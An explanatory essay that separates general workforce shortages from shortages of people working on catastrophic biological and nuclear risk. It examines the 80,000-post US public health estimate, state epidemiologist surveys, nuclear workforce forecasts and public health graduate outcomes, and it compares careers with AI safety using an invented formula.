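# General workforce shortages and shortages of people working on catastrophic risk in public health, biosecurity and nuclear fields

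## Two kinds of shortage and why they are confused

Public health departments and nuclear employers have long complained that they cannot get enough workers. *Staffing Up*, a 2021 report from the Public Health National Center for Innovations and the de Beaumont Foundation, estimates that US state and local health departments need at least 80,000 more full-time posts. A reported lack of workers across a whole occupation or sector, like this one, is a general workforce shortage. A much smaller body of work, close to these sectors, deals with the worst events they might face, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that kills a large part of humanity. Some people choosing a career compare that work with AI safety, and they can easily end up using the large figures for general shortages in the comparison.

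A sector can be short of workers without every part of it being short. A school district may badly need maths teachers and still receive sixty applications for one headship. Preventing the worst pandemics is part of public health, but a general shortage of public health workers doesn't show that this work is short of people too, or that a newcomer would be needed more there than in AI safety. Likewise, a shortage of nuclear engineers doesn't show a shortage of people working to prevent nuclear war.

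Some published advocacy argues that staff shortages leave countries less prepared for outbreaks. *Staffing Up*, a web page by the advocacy group Trust for America's Health that takes its title from the 80,000-post estimate, says that budget and staffing cuts "have weakened America's health security". *Applied epidemiology is an intelligent investment*, a policy brief from the Australian National University, argues that most countries had too few applied epidemiologists when COVID-19 arrived, and that the world must fix this to be better prepared for the next pandemic. Bukedde's *Bridging gap*, an article on a Ugandan news site, calls Africa's lack of field epidemiologists "a major risk". All of this may well be correct about outbreaks in general, but none of the three sources claims that too few people work on the most extreme pandemics, so a reader who concludes this has inferred it.

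The American Public Health Association's *Public Health Workforce* distinguishes basic services from crisis response. It says health departments need the 80,000 extra employees "just to provide basic public health services, let alone respond to major crises".

In the online discussion *I agree that the average college student encountering EA today should focus*, a commenter called AI safety "already hypercompetitive" and thought there was much better evidence of danger from nuclear bombs and major pandemics. This argument is based on crowding and the strength of the evidence and does not use workforce figures, so the full inference is best treated as an easy mistake to make rather than anyone's stated position.

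### What counts as work on the worst case

Catastrophe-focused work aims mainly to prevent or limit a worst-case biological or nuclear disaster. A county epidemiologist who traces measles contacts has skills that would be useful in an extreme pandemic, but the job is not catastrophe-focused because the county funds it to control measles.

The usual term on the biological side is global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR), the risk of a biological event so severe that it overwhelms governments and societies worldwide. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes such an event as a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together could not control. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, defines it as one that damages human civilisation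 so severely that its long-term survival might be in doubt.

Neither wording gives a number, and the thresholds others have proposed differ widely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, loosely set global catastrophe at 100 million deaths. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, put the rough threshold at a tenth of the human population, or nearly 800 million people, in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. (80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation; its name is unrelated to the 80,000 health posts.) COVID-19 falls well short of both thresholds, with about fifteen million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 according to *For the Good of the Globe*.

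Which jobs count as work on catastrophic risk depends on where the threshold is set. Lewis excludes antibiotic resistance, for which a worst-case model gave 100 million deaths over 35 years, because humanity spent most of its past without antibiotics. The same scenario is borderline under Millett and Snyder-Beattie's threshold. Whether a hospital specialist in resistant infections counts as working on catastrophic risk could therefore depend on the definition used.

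Nuclear risk reduction is work to make nuclear war, accidental use or the spread of nuclear weapons less likely, or to make nuclear war less deadly. It overlaps less with the nuclear workforce than the shared word "nuclear" suggests. For example, a welder at a nuclear power station is part of that workforce but does little or nothing to reduce the risk of nuclear war. An arms-control negotiator who works on that risk every day may never have studied engineering.

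AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. Besides technical research, it includes policy, operations, grantmaking and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training new people). *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* treats these as parts of the field with their own hiring problems.

### Three things people call a shortage

American economists took up the word "shortage" in the 1950s, when employers and officials were worried about a lack of engineers. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *Demand and Supply*, noticed that hardly anyone in the debate had defined it. One meaning was that the country had fewer engineers than some social goal required, such as enough to fight a major war in a particular way or ten per cent more than a hostile power was thought to have. This is a need-based gap, the difference between present staff and the number the work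 requires, as estimated by a model or an employer, whether or not anyone will pay for them.

The African figure is a clear example because it was calculated without reference to any budget. Applying a recommended ratio of one epidemiologist per 200,000 people to a population of 1.3 billion gives 6,500 epidemiologists, and Bukedde reports that the continent has barely half that many. The American estimate is similar. Route Fifty (2021), a news site covering state and local government, reported that the analysis behind it did not recommend particular types of employee or estimate what 80,000 of them would cost.

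A funded vacancy is an open post that an employer has the money to fill now. In a 1960s study of skilled and technical occupations in Chicago and St. Louis, Walter Franke and Irvin Sobel counted a shortage only where employers had long been unable to fill, at going wages, positions "for which there were budgeted funds". *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?* (Veneri, 1999), an article by an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes their study and adds that vacancies alone do not prove a shortage. Even a market in balance has some vacancies, because people retire and move house.

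A market shortage exists when employers cannot fill funded vacancies at the going wage. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, require the imbalance between supply and demand to be "sustained" and tie it to the prevailing wage and working conditions at a particular place and time. They concede that nobody has a precise line between a shortage and a merely tight market. They also expect employers in a real shortage to respond by advertising more widely, paying for overtime, lowering entry requirements, raising pay or turning down work. Complaints from employers who do none of these things are weak evidence of a shortage.

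Blank and Stigler's own test for a shortage was relative pay. If demand for engineers had exceeded supply, employers would have bid against each other and engineers' salaries would have risen relative to other people's. Instead, engineering salaries fell by about a third relative to the average earnings of all wage and salary employees between 1929 and the early 1950s, and by 40 per cent relative to physicians' incomes up to 1951. Engineers' relative pay rose somewhat after the Korean War broke out, but only briefly. Blank and Stigler concluded that there was no evidence of a substantial shortage, and correctly predicted that this would surprise many readers.

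They wrote that the finding had no relevance to shortages measured by a standard other than the market's, "which may be very important". A need-based gap can be real, since a country may need more epidemiologists than it employs. But an applicant cannot tell from the size of that need whether anyone is hiring.

The pay test also assumes that pay is free to change. Blank and Stigler found that this held for engineers, since the largest private employer had only about 2 per cent of the profession, too little to hold salaries down. Pay is less free to change in a public body with a fixed pay scale. Veneri gives the example of school systems that must pay maths teachers the same as all other teachers and so lose maths graduates to private firms. In such jobs, flat pay does not rule out a market shortage, and whether funded posts stay empty is better evidence.

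Even where pay is free to rise, it takes time to do so. Arrow and Capron (1959) made this point in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, which returned to the case of engineers and reached a conclusion more favourable to employers. Employers must notice that posts are staying empty at the current salary and decide to offer more, and workers must then hear about the better offers and act on them. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, pay stays below the level needed to fill the posts, and vacancies persist for years while salaries rise. Arrow and Capron called this a "dynamic shortage". It requires a rapid and lasting rise in demand, a supply of workers that responds only weakly to pay, and slow reactions by employers and workers.

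The mathematics is in a companion paper, Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*. Arrow treats many linked markets at once, but for a single market the model comes down to one line:

dX/dt = e − (a + b)kX

X is the number of unfilled vacancies, and e is the number of posts that growing demand adds each year. A one-unit rise in pay increases the number of workers by a and reduces the number of posts by b. The speed of reaction, k, is the yearly rise in pay per unfilled vacancy. If supply and demand start in balance, X rises towards a ceiling of e / ((a + b)k) and stays near it for as long as demand keeps growing at the same rate.

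As an invented example, suppose demand adds 100 posts a year, each $1,000 increase in salary cuts vacancies by 20, and employers raise pay by $20 a year for each unfilled post. Vacancies then settle at 250 and pay rises by $5,000 a year. If employers raise pay by $40 per unfilled post instead, vacancies settle at 125, but pay still rises by $5,000 a year. If a law freezes pay, vacancies keep growing as long as funded demand does.

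Long training adds a further delay, so a shortage may end before the students who respond to it qualify. Freeman and Salzman (2018), in *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"*, describe what happened in petroleum engineering after demand jumped early this century. Companies raised starting pay, and student numbers began to climb within two or three years. By 2015, American universities were producing five times as many graduates in the subject as in 2005–2006, which was more than the industry was hiring, and the price of oil had fallen. Even a true market shortage is therefore a poor guide for someone choosing a career that takes five years to qualify for.

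Freeman and Salzman are more sceptical of shortage claims in general. They describe research on how data on pay, jobs and enrolment failed to match "what seemed like perpetual claims of shortages" of American scientists and engineers. One set of alarms in the 1980s involved the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, and its head eventually apologised for them. Veneri's own screening also supports scepticism. She looked for occupations in which employment and pay had grown much faster than average between 1992 and 1997 while unemployment stayed low. Seven of 68 occupations met these criteria, and she could find independent reports of a shortage for only one of them, special education teachers.

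### Why graduates can be out of work while a gap stands open

An invented county health department has 100 staff but needs 180 according to a staffing model, so its need-based gap is 80. The county board has funded 103 posts, which leaves three vacancies. Forty public health graduates apply, and 37 do not get jobs. The department is badly understaffed by the model's standard, but there is no market shortage because it can fill every funded post. More graduates would only mean more unsuccessful applicants, since the department cannot close the gap until the board funds more posts.

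Barnow and colleagues describe how, when government sets pay low, a labour market can clear in the economist's sense and still supply fewer workers than society would like. They call this a "social demand shortage", a term borrowed from Arrow and Capron. Fixed budgets can have the same effect. Public health is prone to such shortages because no customer pays for much of what it produces, such as the prevention of outbreaks. Work to reduce nuclear risk and GCBRs is even more prone to them, since most of the people who would benefit live in other countries or are not yet born. Lewis makes this argument about GCBRs, and expects markets and political systems to provide too little protection against them. If so, the need-based gap in catastrophe-focused work could be very large while funded vacancies remain few, and newcomers would struggle to find jobs even though the field badly needs people.

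A milder disagreement concerns the quality of applicants. Veneri notes that employers used to a certain calibre of applicant may report a shortage when such applicants become scarce, even though qualified people are available and take the jobs. Employers in a field can also turn away hundreds of beginners and truthfully say that they cannot find experienced staff.

### What an entrant should multiply

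For someone choosing between jobs, the quantity of interest is how much their choice changes work on the worst case. A rough version is a product of three numbers:

chance of being hired × value over the next candidate × share of the job that bears on the worst case

Value over the next candidate is how much more a hired person achieves than the person the employer would otherwise have taken, given here as a fraction of what the job achieves. It is 1 if the post would have stayed empty and 0 if the runner-up would have done equally well. It varies by role as well as by field. Lewis thought that a vaccine scientist who cares about extreme risks was "reasonably replaceable by another competent vaccinologist", but that someone with the same concerns who allocates a science budget was much harder to replace.

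The three senses of shortage affect this product differently. An unfunded need-based gap changes neither a candidate's chance of being hired nor their value over the next candidate. Funded vacancies raise the chance of being hired. A market shortage raises that chance and also the value over the next candidate, because there may not be one. None of them affects the share of the job that concerns the worst case. A general workforce shortage is especially misleading about that share, because it can raise the other two factors in jobs where the share is close to zero.

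All the figures in this table are invented.

| Job | Chance of being hired | Value over the next candidate | Share bearing on the worst case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health department | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Catastrophe-focused biology | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.004 |
| AI safety | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Health department, wrongly counted as wholly catastrophe-focused | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.300 |

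On these numbers AI safety ranks first, followed by the health department and then, slightly behind, the specialist biology job. The specialist job's perfect relevance doesn't make up for the 2 per cent chance of getting in and a runner-up who is nearly as good. The faulty inference replaces the health department's relevance of 0.02 with 1, which inflates its score fifty-fold to 0.30. That is thirty times the score for AI safety, when it should be lower.

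The correct ranking is not robust either. If one thirtieth of the health-department job (about 3.3 per cent) bore on the worst case, it would tie with AI safety, and at 4 per cent it would be ahead. Few people could tell without studying a real job whether its share is 2 per cent or 4.

The formula also does not cover a whole career. Catastrophe-focused organisations recruit from the general workforce in health departments, laboratories and government agencies, so a job with a low product may lead to one with a higher product. Lewis, writing early in the COVID-19 pandemic, saw few openings for direct work on GCBRs and suggested conventional jobs in related areas as a "holding pattern". To include this benefit in the value of a health-department job, an entrant would have to estimate how much the job improves the chance of getting the later post, multiply that by the later post's value, and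 add the result to the job's own product.

Finally, the table counts a unit of work against an extreme pandemic the same as a unit of work against an AI catastrophe. A real comparison must also consider how large each risk is and how much one more person's work would reduce it. In the invented example, the AI safety place is worth two and a half times the specialist biology job, so an entrant who thinks a unit of work on biological catastrophe is more than two and a half times as valuable as one on AI should prefer biology. Lewis, however, thought AI was probably the greater risk overall, though not by so much that it should outweigh a person's particular skills.

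## Staffing models and forecasts of how many workers are needed

### How four states became a national figure

The estimate of 80,000 missing public health posts began with costing exercises in which health departments in Colorado, Ohio, Oregon and Washington estimated what it would take to provide the Foundational Public Health Services in full. US public health leaders drew up this minimum package of services in 2013 and 2014. It includes assessing the population's health, controlling communicable disease and preventing injuries. The Public Health Accreditation Board's *Protecting the Public's Health* (2021), the methods report behind *Staffing Up*, explains how researchers extrapolated from those four states to the whole country.

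The sample was 168 local health departments and three state ones, although the report's breakdown suggests that the 168 may include the three. Departments in Colorado, Oregon and Washington used zero-based budgeting, costing a full service from scratch instead of adding to the previous year's budget. Ohio's departments estimated how much of each service they already provided, and the researchers calculated the hours of work needed to provide the rest. One full-time equivalent (FTE) meant 2,080 hours a year, or 40 hours a week. The researchers also converted spending on contractors into FTEs, so that departments that used contractors would not appear to have less labour than they did.

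The team then related the number of staff needed to the population served. They tried other factors, such as how rural an area was and which services it offered, but population alone gave the best predictions. Applying this relationship to all 2,450 local health departments in the country, they estimated that the departments needed 53,402 more FTEs, on top of an estimated 72,817 already doing this work.

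Three state departments were too few to support a separate model for states, so the researchers used a 2017 survey to see how the staff of each service were split between local and state departments, and assumed that the split would stay the same. In environmental health, for instance, 78 per cent of staff worked for local departments and 22 per cent for state departments. If local departments needed twice as many environmental health workers under the model, the estimate for state departments doubled too. By this method, states needed 26,030 posts on top of the existing 31,000 or so. Nearly a third of the estimated national gap therefore depends on the assumption of a constant split, and the report acknowledges that later research could reasonably revise the figure up or down.

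The two parts add up to 79,432. After rounding, the published estimate is that 80,000 more FTEs are needed, 54,000 in local departments and 26,000 in state ones, which would raise the total from 103,500 to 183,500. The starting figure includes only staff working on foundational services, whom the researchers estimated to be 52 per cent of the roughly 200,000 FTEs in state and local health departments. The new posts would increase that group by nearly 80 per cent and the whole workforce by about 40 per cent.

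The local gap varies greatly with the size of the department:

| Population served | FTEs now | FTEs needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25,000 | 4,000 | 13,000 | 230% |
| 25,000–49,999 | 5,500 | 13,000 | 140% |
| 50,000–99,999 | 7,000 | 15,000 | 110% |
| 100,000–199,999 | 8,500 | 14,500 | 70% |
| 200,000–499,999 | 14,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| 500,000 or more | 33,500 | 51,000 | 50% |

The estimate in the bottom row is the least certain. It accounts for 17,500 new posts, almost a third of the local total, but the sample included only 11 departments serving more than 500,000 people. All four states also leave much of public health to local government, which not all states do. The departments assessed their own needs, and did so before COVID-19, in Oregon's case as early as 2016.

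Thirteen of the 28 members of the project's steering committee answered a survey about the draft figure. Most found it reasonable and some thought it too small, but many were reluctant to support it without more detail about the method. In separate interviews, one participant doubted that a state with different politics and finances would accept Oregon's standards. Another recalled a calculator for contact tracers that had recommended hiring roughly 100,000, a number "so unrealistic that we just wrote it off". *Staffing Up and Sustaining the Public Health Workforce*, by Leider, McCullough and colleagues, is a later, peer-reviewed version of the estimate. It uses the same 168 departments, so it is not an independent check.

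The 80,000 posts in the *Staffing Up* research brief are for basic services only, so the estimate excludes workers "temporarily required to respond to the extensive needs of pandemics". It also excludes services beyond the minimum package, which take up around a third of staff time in Ohio's local departments. The brief puts 5,000 posts, about 6 per cent of the total, under "all hazards", which covers general emergency readiness. Route Fifty therefore went slightly too far in reporting that the new staff would not equip departments to prepare for emergencies. A further 6,000 posts are for communicable disease, and 13,000 are for chronic disease and injury.

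Brian Castrucci, who runs the de Beaumont Foundation, told Route Fifty that the estimate deliberately left out occupations and costs to keep the message simple. He said that nurses, epidemiologists or other disease experts could do some of the work, and that it would probably cost at least several billion dollars. He regarded it as an open question who would fill the gap, "and with what money". A calculator released in autumn 2022 lets a department estimate how many staff it needs and of what type, according to the foundation's *State and local public health departments need an 80% increase*.

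### What state epidemiologists say they need

There is a separate national figure for epidemiologists. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), which represents epidemiologists in government health departments, has surveyed the states every few years since 2001. Its *2024 Epidemiology Capacity Assessment Report* (2026) gives the latest results. CSTE sends the survey to each state or territorial epidemiologist, usually the health department's senior person responsible for tracking disease, who can ask programme leads and personnel managers for help. All 50 states, the District of Columbia and eight territories replied between January and April 2024.

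The survey counts people as epidemiologists if they do an epidemiologist's work, whatever their job title. It then asks how many more the department would need to reach full capacity in three services: monitoring the population's health, investigating health problems, and evaluation and research. Respondents do not have to use a formula based on population or caseload. They give an expert judgement about their own department, which they know well but also have a stake in.

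The states and the District of Columbia had 5,706 epidemiologists and said they needed 2,537 more, an increase of 44 per cent. Infectious disease accounted for 1,019 of the extra posts, but that category includes HIV, tuberculosis and infections caught in hospital. Relative to current staff, the largest need was in mental health, where the states had 19 epidemiologists and wanted 80.

Preparedness and disaster epidemiology had 145 people and needed 58 more, which is about 2 per cent of the total need. The states also wanted 80 more epidemiologists in genomics and 54 more in wastewater surveillance, which can both help detect a new pathogen. With these included, the share is still under 8 per cent. Across all the states and territories, CSTE found 29 FTEs working on outbreak forecasts and models of how disease spreads. It also found that 79 per cent of departments had nobody dedicated to this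 work, and the most common reason they gave was cost.

Earlier rounds of the survey make the 2024 figure harder to interpret. The first row below comes from *Assessment of Epidemiology Capacity in State Health Departments*, which covers 2017.

| Year | Epidemiologists employed | More wanted | Total for full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3,369 | 1,199 | 4,568 |
| 2021 | 4,135 | 2,196 | 6,331 |
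| 2024 | 5,706 | 2,537 | 8,243 |

In 2017 the states thought that about 4,570 epidemiologists would be enough. By 2024 they had over 1,100 more than that, and they wanted twice as many extra posts as before. COVID-19 probably explains part of the change, as it exposed weaknesses that respondents may not have noticed in 2017. The work has also changed, with the number of epidemiologists in informatics, who manage and analyse health data, rising from 96 to 685. Many of the respondents are also different people, since just over half of the state and territorial epidemiologists in 2024 had held the post for less than five years. A need measured by asking states how many epidemiologists they want can keep growing through a hiring boom, so its size is a poor guide to how hard departments are finding it to recruit.

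Vacancies are a stricter measure. The states had 939 vacant posts for epidemiologists in 2024, and their personnel departments intended to fill 685. The figure of 685 is closer to a count of funded vacancies, because CSTE counts a post as vacant if work is available and could start within 30 days, and requires nothing more. Filling all 939 posts would meet 37 per cent of the states' stated need. (CSTE also writes that this would enlarge the workforce by 37 per cent, but 939 is only about 16 per cent of the workforce of 5,706.) Preparedness had 33 vacancies nationwide.

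The states also expected to lose about 1,020 epidemiologists when pandemic funding ended, more than their total number of vacancies. One respondent said they could not recruit at all because the budget was uncertain.

The state survey leaves out people who work for cities and counties. Big Cities Health Coalition (2024) found that 35 big-city departments needed 755 more epidemiologists, an increase of 41 per cent. The National Governors Association (2022) reported that public health laboratories needed about 3,000 more FTEs, based on a survey of 84 laboratory directors. This figure is closer to an estimate for pandemic work than the 80,000 is, because it includes staff for "appropriate preparedness and response capabilities", but it does not separate them from staff for everyday testing. Adding these numbers to the 80,000 could count the same missing post more than once.

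### Forecasts for nuclear power

A forecast for nuclear power depends on how many reactors companies build or restart. In May 2026 the National Center for Energy Analytics, a US energy research group, published a forecast by Vinoski and Hiatt (2026), in *The Nuclear Workforce*. It rests on a study that the centre commissioned from the University of Southern California, which drew on industry estimates and on the reports and announcements of reactor operators. There are three scenarios:

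| Scenario | Main assumptions | Peak workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Only Palisades and Three Mile Island restart; new large reactors come late | 57,000–60,000 |
| Middle | US nuclear generation grows by 5–10 per cent by 2030 | 66,000–67,300 |
| High | All the candidate plants restart, including Indian Point; large reactors come faster and the first small modular reactors go ahead | 80,000–85,000 |

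In the middle scenario, direct employment rises from about 52,900 in 2025 to just over 66,000 by 2031. It then falls to roughly 60,800 in 2035 as construction finishes, reversing about two fifths of the increase. A student who started a long degree in 2026 could graduate just as the number of jobs began to fall.

The size of the lasting increase depends on the starting figure. Vinoski and Hiatt also put the current workforce at about 57,900, a Department of Energy number for workers in nuclear electricity generation. From that starting point, the gain by 2035 is 2,900 jobs instead of 7,900, and there is almost no growth in the low scenario.

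Much of the increase would be in skilled trades. Electricians, welders, pipefitters and similar workers make up 50–60 per cent of the workforce while a new plant is being built. Vinoski and Hiatt expect their number to rise from 8,200–9,100 in 2025 to 16,000–21,500 in 2030, and the number of engineers to rise from 6,900–7,400 to 9,200–10,400. The 2030 figures are upper estimates that fit the Trump administration's expansion plans. Reactor operators are the tightest constraint because each needs 18 to 24 months of training for a licence. Tradespeople can come from other industries, but many would need extra nuclear certification, and data centres and new factories are competing for them.

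Vinoski, who wrote the commentary on the forecast, believes that the gap between the skilled workers needed and those available "widens rapidly toward mid-century". The published scenarios end in 2035, when employment in the middle one is already below its peak. His claim about mid-century makes more sense given President Trump's goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. Vinoski concludes that if the country cannot find the workers for that, it will have to accept a longer timeline. A longer timeline would reduce the number of workers needed each year even if no more were trained, so there is a shortage only if the schedule stays fixed.

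### Retirements in the nuclear weapons workforce

Concern about the workforce that maintains US nuclear weapons is as much about age and experience as about numbers. The main source is *Is the National Nuclear Enterprise Workforce Postured to Modernize the Triad?*, a study by Werber, Klotz and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The triad is the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons. The Defense Department commissioned the study to brief new officials, and the team had 90 days in early 2021 to do it. They reviewed documents, interviewed 27 people and analysed budgets and census data, concentrating on federal scientists, engineers and procurement staff.

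They found what they called an "age bathtub". Many employees were close to retirement, many had very little experience, and relatively few were in between, so a chart of the workforce would be high at both ends and low in the middle. Interviewees expected more retirements once the pandemic subsided. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, sometimes employed a departing expert and a successor at the same time so the expert could train the successor, though most such arrangements were small.

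The RAND study does not estimate the total shortage. The agencies could not always supply staffing data in time, and the Defense Department had no clear definition of who belonged to its nuclear workforce. Werber and colleagues therefore used budgets as a rough guide to demand, but warned that staff numbers usually grow less than spending. NNSA's weapons budget was due to rise by about 60 per cent, from $10 billion in the 2019 fiscal year to almost $16 billion in 2025. At the Defense Department, development spending was due to nearly triple for missiles but was already peaking for aircraft. Most staff cannot switch between the two, so one programme could be short of people while another was letting them go.

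Employers caused some of the hiring difficulty themselves. One interviewee described six Air Force recruiters travelling to the same jobs event in Puerto Rico to compete with each other. When agencies hired mid-career workers, they often took them from other parts of the nuclear weapons workforce, so filling one vacancy opened another. Slow security clearances, ageing buildings and better pay in private industry also put people off.

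The most relevant finding for newcomers is that recruitment was "overly tilted toward junior staff". The agencies needed people who could contribute within a few years, and beginners might not learn quickly enough. Beginners were also applying in reasonable numbers to at least one programme, an NNSA graduate fellowship that had 238 applicants in 2019–2020 and hired 47. Werber and colleagues suggested recruiting more mid-career people from industries such as shipbuilding, where 47 per cent of workers were aged 35 to 54.

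The study describes the workforce near the start of a long building programme. Its budget figures run only to 2025, and the team thought demand might eventually fall after the busiest period. Because the study takes renewing the arsenal as its goal, the demand it describes is for people to build missiles and warheads. It does not assess whether the country has enough people to negotiate limits on them.

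### The shortage forecast for the mid-1990s

Warnings about nuclear workers date back to at least 1990, when the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, forecast a shortage of nuclear engineers by the middle of the decade. Twombly, in *Undergraduate Enrollment Drop Threatens Nuclear Science*, reported that undergraduate enrolment in the subject had fallen from 2,095 in 1977 to 1,001 in 1991, which seemed to support the forecast.

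Falling enrolment leads to a shortage only if employers still want as many graduates as before. No company began building a new power reactor in the United States during the 1990s, and owners closed several existing plants early, including Trojan in Oregon and Maine Yankee. New construction therefore did not create the demand that could have made a shortage severe. The forecast could still have been right, because employers had to replace people who retired, and enrolment figures do not show whether they managed to. But some students may have avoided the subject because they expected few jobs, in which case weak demand partly caused the fall in enrolment.

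The 2026 forecast could be wrong in the same way. Its high scenario has over 20,000 more workers at the peak than its low one, largely because it includes construction and restarts that may not happen. Someone who trains for the high scenario is relying on decisions by utilities, regulators and several future governments.

### Need without a budget

All these estimates depend on assumptions about the work to be done, and they are most useful to people who can decide whether to fund it. A legislator who wants every county to have the minimum public health services can learn from *Staffing Up* that providing them would take tens of thousands of workers, although the true figure could be 60,000 or 100,000.

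On the website for its *Epidemiology Capacity Assessment*, CSTE asks universities to promote the field as a career, but its requests to policymakers are mostly for money. They include at least $120 million a year in core federal funding for epidemiology and laboratories, at least $340 million a year for data systems, and permanent posts for staff hired during the pandemic. These requests suggest that the shortage is less of graduates than of the funded vacancies that applicants need.

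The estimates are even less informative about catastrophe-focused work, because a staffing model counts only the tasks its designers include. None of these models includes stopping someone from ordering the DNA of a dangerous virus or reducing the risk of an accidental missile launch. To produce a comparable estimate, someone would first have to list the tasks involved and decide how well they should be done. Public health leaders took about a year to draw up their minimum package, even though it covered services that health departments had provided for decades.

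## Graduates, pay, vacancies and layoffs in public health and nuclear engineering

If health departments and nuclear employers cannot fill the posts they have money for, vacancies should stay open for a long time, graduates should find work in the field easily, and pay should rise fast where employers are free to raise it. The figures in this section are for the United States, apart from one European survey.

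### Where public health graduates go

*Early-Career Workforce Trends*, a news item from the Association of Schools and Programs of Public Health (ASPPH), reports the broadest study of first jobs, with results for 53,463 people who graduated between 2015 and 2018. After graduating, 73 per cent had a job, 15 per cent continued studying, 5 per cent entered a fellowship, internship or similar programme, and 6 per cent were not employed. The true share without work may be higher, because people without a job may be less willing to reply to such a survey. The full group was 64,592 people, according to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *The Public Health Employment Picture*, so the schools did not know what had happened to about one in six.

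Few of these graduates went to work for government. *New study recommends ways to strengthen the governmental public health workforce* (McDill, 2025) reports that 19 per cent of people with graduate degrees did, as did 10 per cent of people who finished bachelor's degrees between 2015 and 2020. ASPPH's *Undergraduate Public Health Degrees Rise in Popularity* puts the bachelor's figure at 8 per cent of those who entered work. It also reports that by 2020 bachelor's graduates outnumbered master's graduates.

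McDill and the de Beaumont Foundation both describe this as a choice by graduates, who the foundation writes opt for private-sector jobs instead. Pay is probably part of the reason. *A review of recruitment and retention strategies in U.S. local health departments* cites a pilot survey of 83 recent graduates in which about 18 per cent named pay as a major deterrent. But the research McDill reports, based on interviews and focus groups at 35 local health departments and 23 schools, also found that many departments rely on interns and lack the money to hire them full-time. A low share of graduates in government could therefore mean that they turned departments down or that departments had few jobs for them.

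More recent figures come from individual schools. *Public Health Job Market 2026* (Jordan, 2026) reports that 87 per cent of the 511 people who graduated from Emory University's school of public health in 2024 had accepted a job or continued their education. Of those who found work, 23 per cent went into government, and average starting pay was $69,000. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Master of Public Health (65 Credit) 2024 Graduate Outcomes* (2026) reports that 94 per cent of graduates from one of its master's programmes were employed or still studying. Both schools are prestigious, so their graduates probably do better than average. Many of the class of 2024 would also have found jobs before the federal cuts of 2025. Emory was still collecting answers from the class of 2025 when Jordan wrote.

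Health departments can also recruit people who never studied public health. ASPPH reports that only 22 per cent of state and local public health workers had a public health degree in 2024, up from 14 per cent in earlier surveys. ASPPH's *New Study Examines Pipeline of Data Scientists for Government Public Health Workforce* counts more than 467,000 graduates in subjects related to data science in 2023. Most of them will never apply to a health department, but a department that can pay enough has a large pool to recruit from.

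### Pay and vacancies for epidemiologists

Epidemiology is a small occupation, with 12,800 jobs in 2025 and median pay of $87,220, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Epidemiologists*, a profile updated in August 2026. The bureau expects employment to grow by 19 per cent by 2035, against 3 per cent for all occupations, but this means only 2,400 more jobs. Counting replacements for people who leave, it projects about 800 openings a year. The schools in the 2015–2018 study produced about 8,000 to 10,000 master's graduates a year. Only some of them had trained in epidemiology, and many wanted other work, but there is no obvious lack of people with the usual entry qualification.

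The median pay of epidemiologists rose by 22.9 per cent between May 2019 and May 2025. Pay in a typical occupation rose by 24.5 per cent, according to WageDex, a website that compiles the bureau's data. By Blank and Stigler's test of relative pay, there was no general shortage of epidemiologists, even though the period included a pandemic.

The average hides large differences between employers. The 2021 figures in this table come from Truity, a careers website that reproduces the bureau's numbers.

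| Employer | Median pay, May 2021 | Median pay, May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State government | $66,840 | $84,410 | +26% |
| Local government | $74,370 | $80,680 | +8% |
| Hospitals | $83,230 | $104,470 | +26% |
| Scientific research and development | $126,470 | $127,410 | +1% |

State governments and hospitals seem to have been competing for staff. However, CSTE asked states for their official salary ranges and found much less movement. The typical minimum for an entry-level epidemiologist rose from $47,000 in 2021 to $54,000 in 2024, roughly in line with inflation of 16 per cent. At every other level except the middle one, salaries did not keep up with prices. States may have been starting new people higher up the range, which would suggest competition, or their staff may simply have become more senior.

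Vacancies are a clearer sign of difficulty. The 939 vacancies that states reported in early 2024 were about 14 per cent of all their epidemiologist posts, filled or not. In 2017, according to *Assessment of Epidemiology Capacity in State Health Departments*, states had 353 vacancies, or a little over 9 per cent. The rise is smaller, from about 8.5 to 11 per cent, if only vacancies that states were trying to fill are counted. CSTE did not measure how long the posts had been empty.

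Slow hiring can also produce vacancies even when there are plenty of applicants. The number of vacant posts at any time is roughly the number that become vacant each year multiplied by the time it takes to fill one, in years. If 20 posts in a department of 100 become vacant each year, a two-month hiring process leaves about three of them vacant at any time, and a six-month process leaves about ten.

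Health officials complain about hiring delays. In *Enumeration of the Public Health Workforce in New York State*, one local official said that hiring a new employee under civil service rules took 30 to 60 days on average. Another described hiring people and then waiting months, sometimes over a year, for the state to offer the exam they needed. Local officials also said that pay was too low to fill posts for epidemiologists, nurses and laboratory workers.

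Some hiring moves a vacancy from one public health employer to another without reducing the total across the sector. *A holistic and sustainable approach to public health staffing and workforce development* describes staff leaving local departments for better-paid remote jobs in state departments and national public health organisations.

States employed 1,571 more epidemiologists in 2024 than in 2021, an increase of 38 per cent. They could hardly have done this without suitable candidates. The evidence for a shortage is strongest in informatics, where states had 120 vacancies and intended to fill 113 of them. In CSTE's survey, 20 per cent of jurisdictions said that being unable to hire people with the right skills was a main difficulty in modernising data systems, though 29 per cent named uncertain funding.

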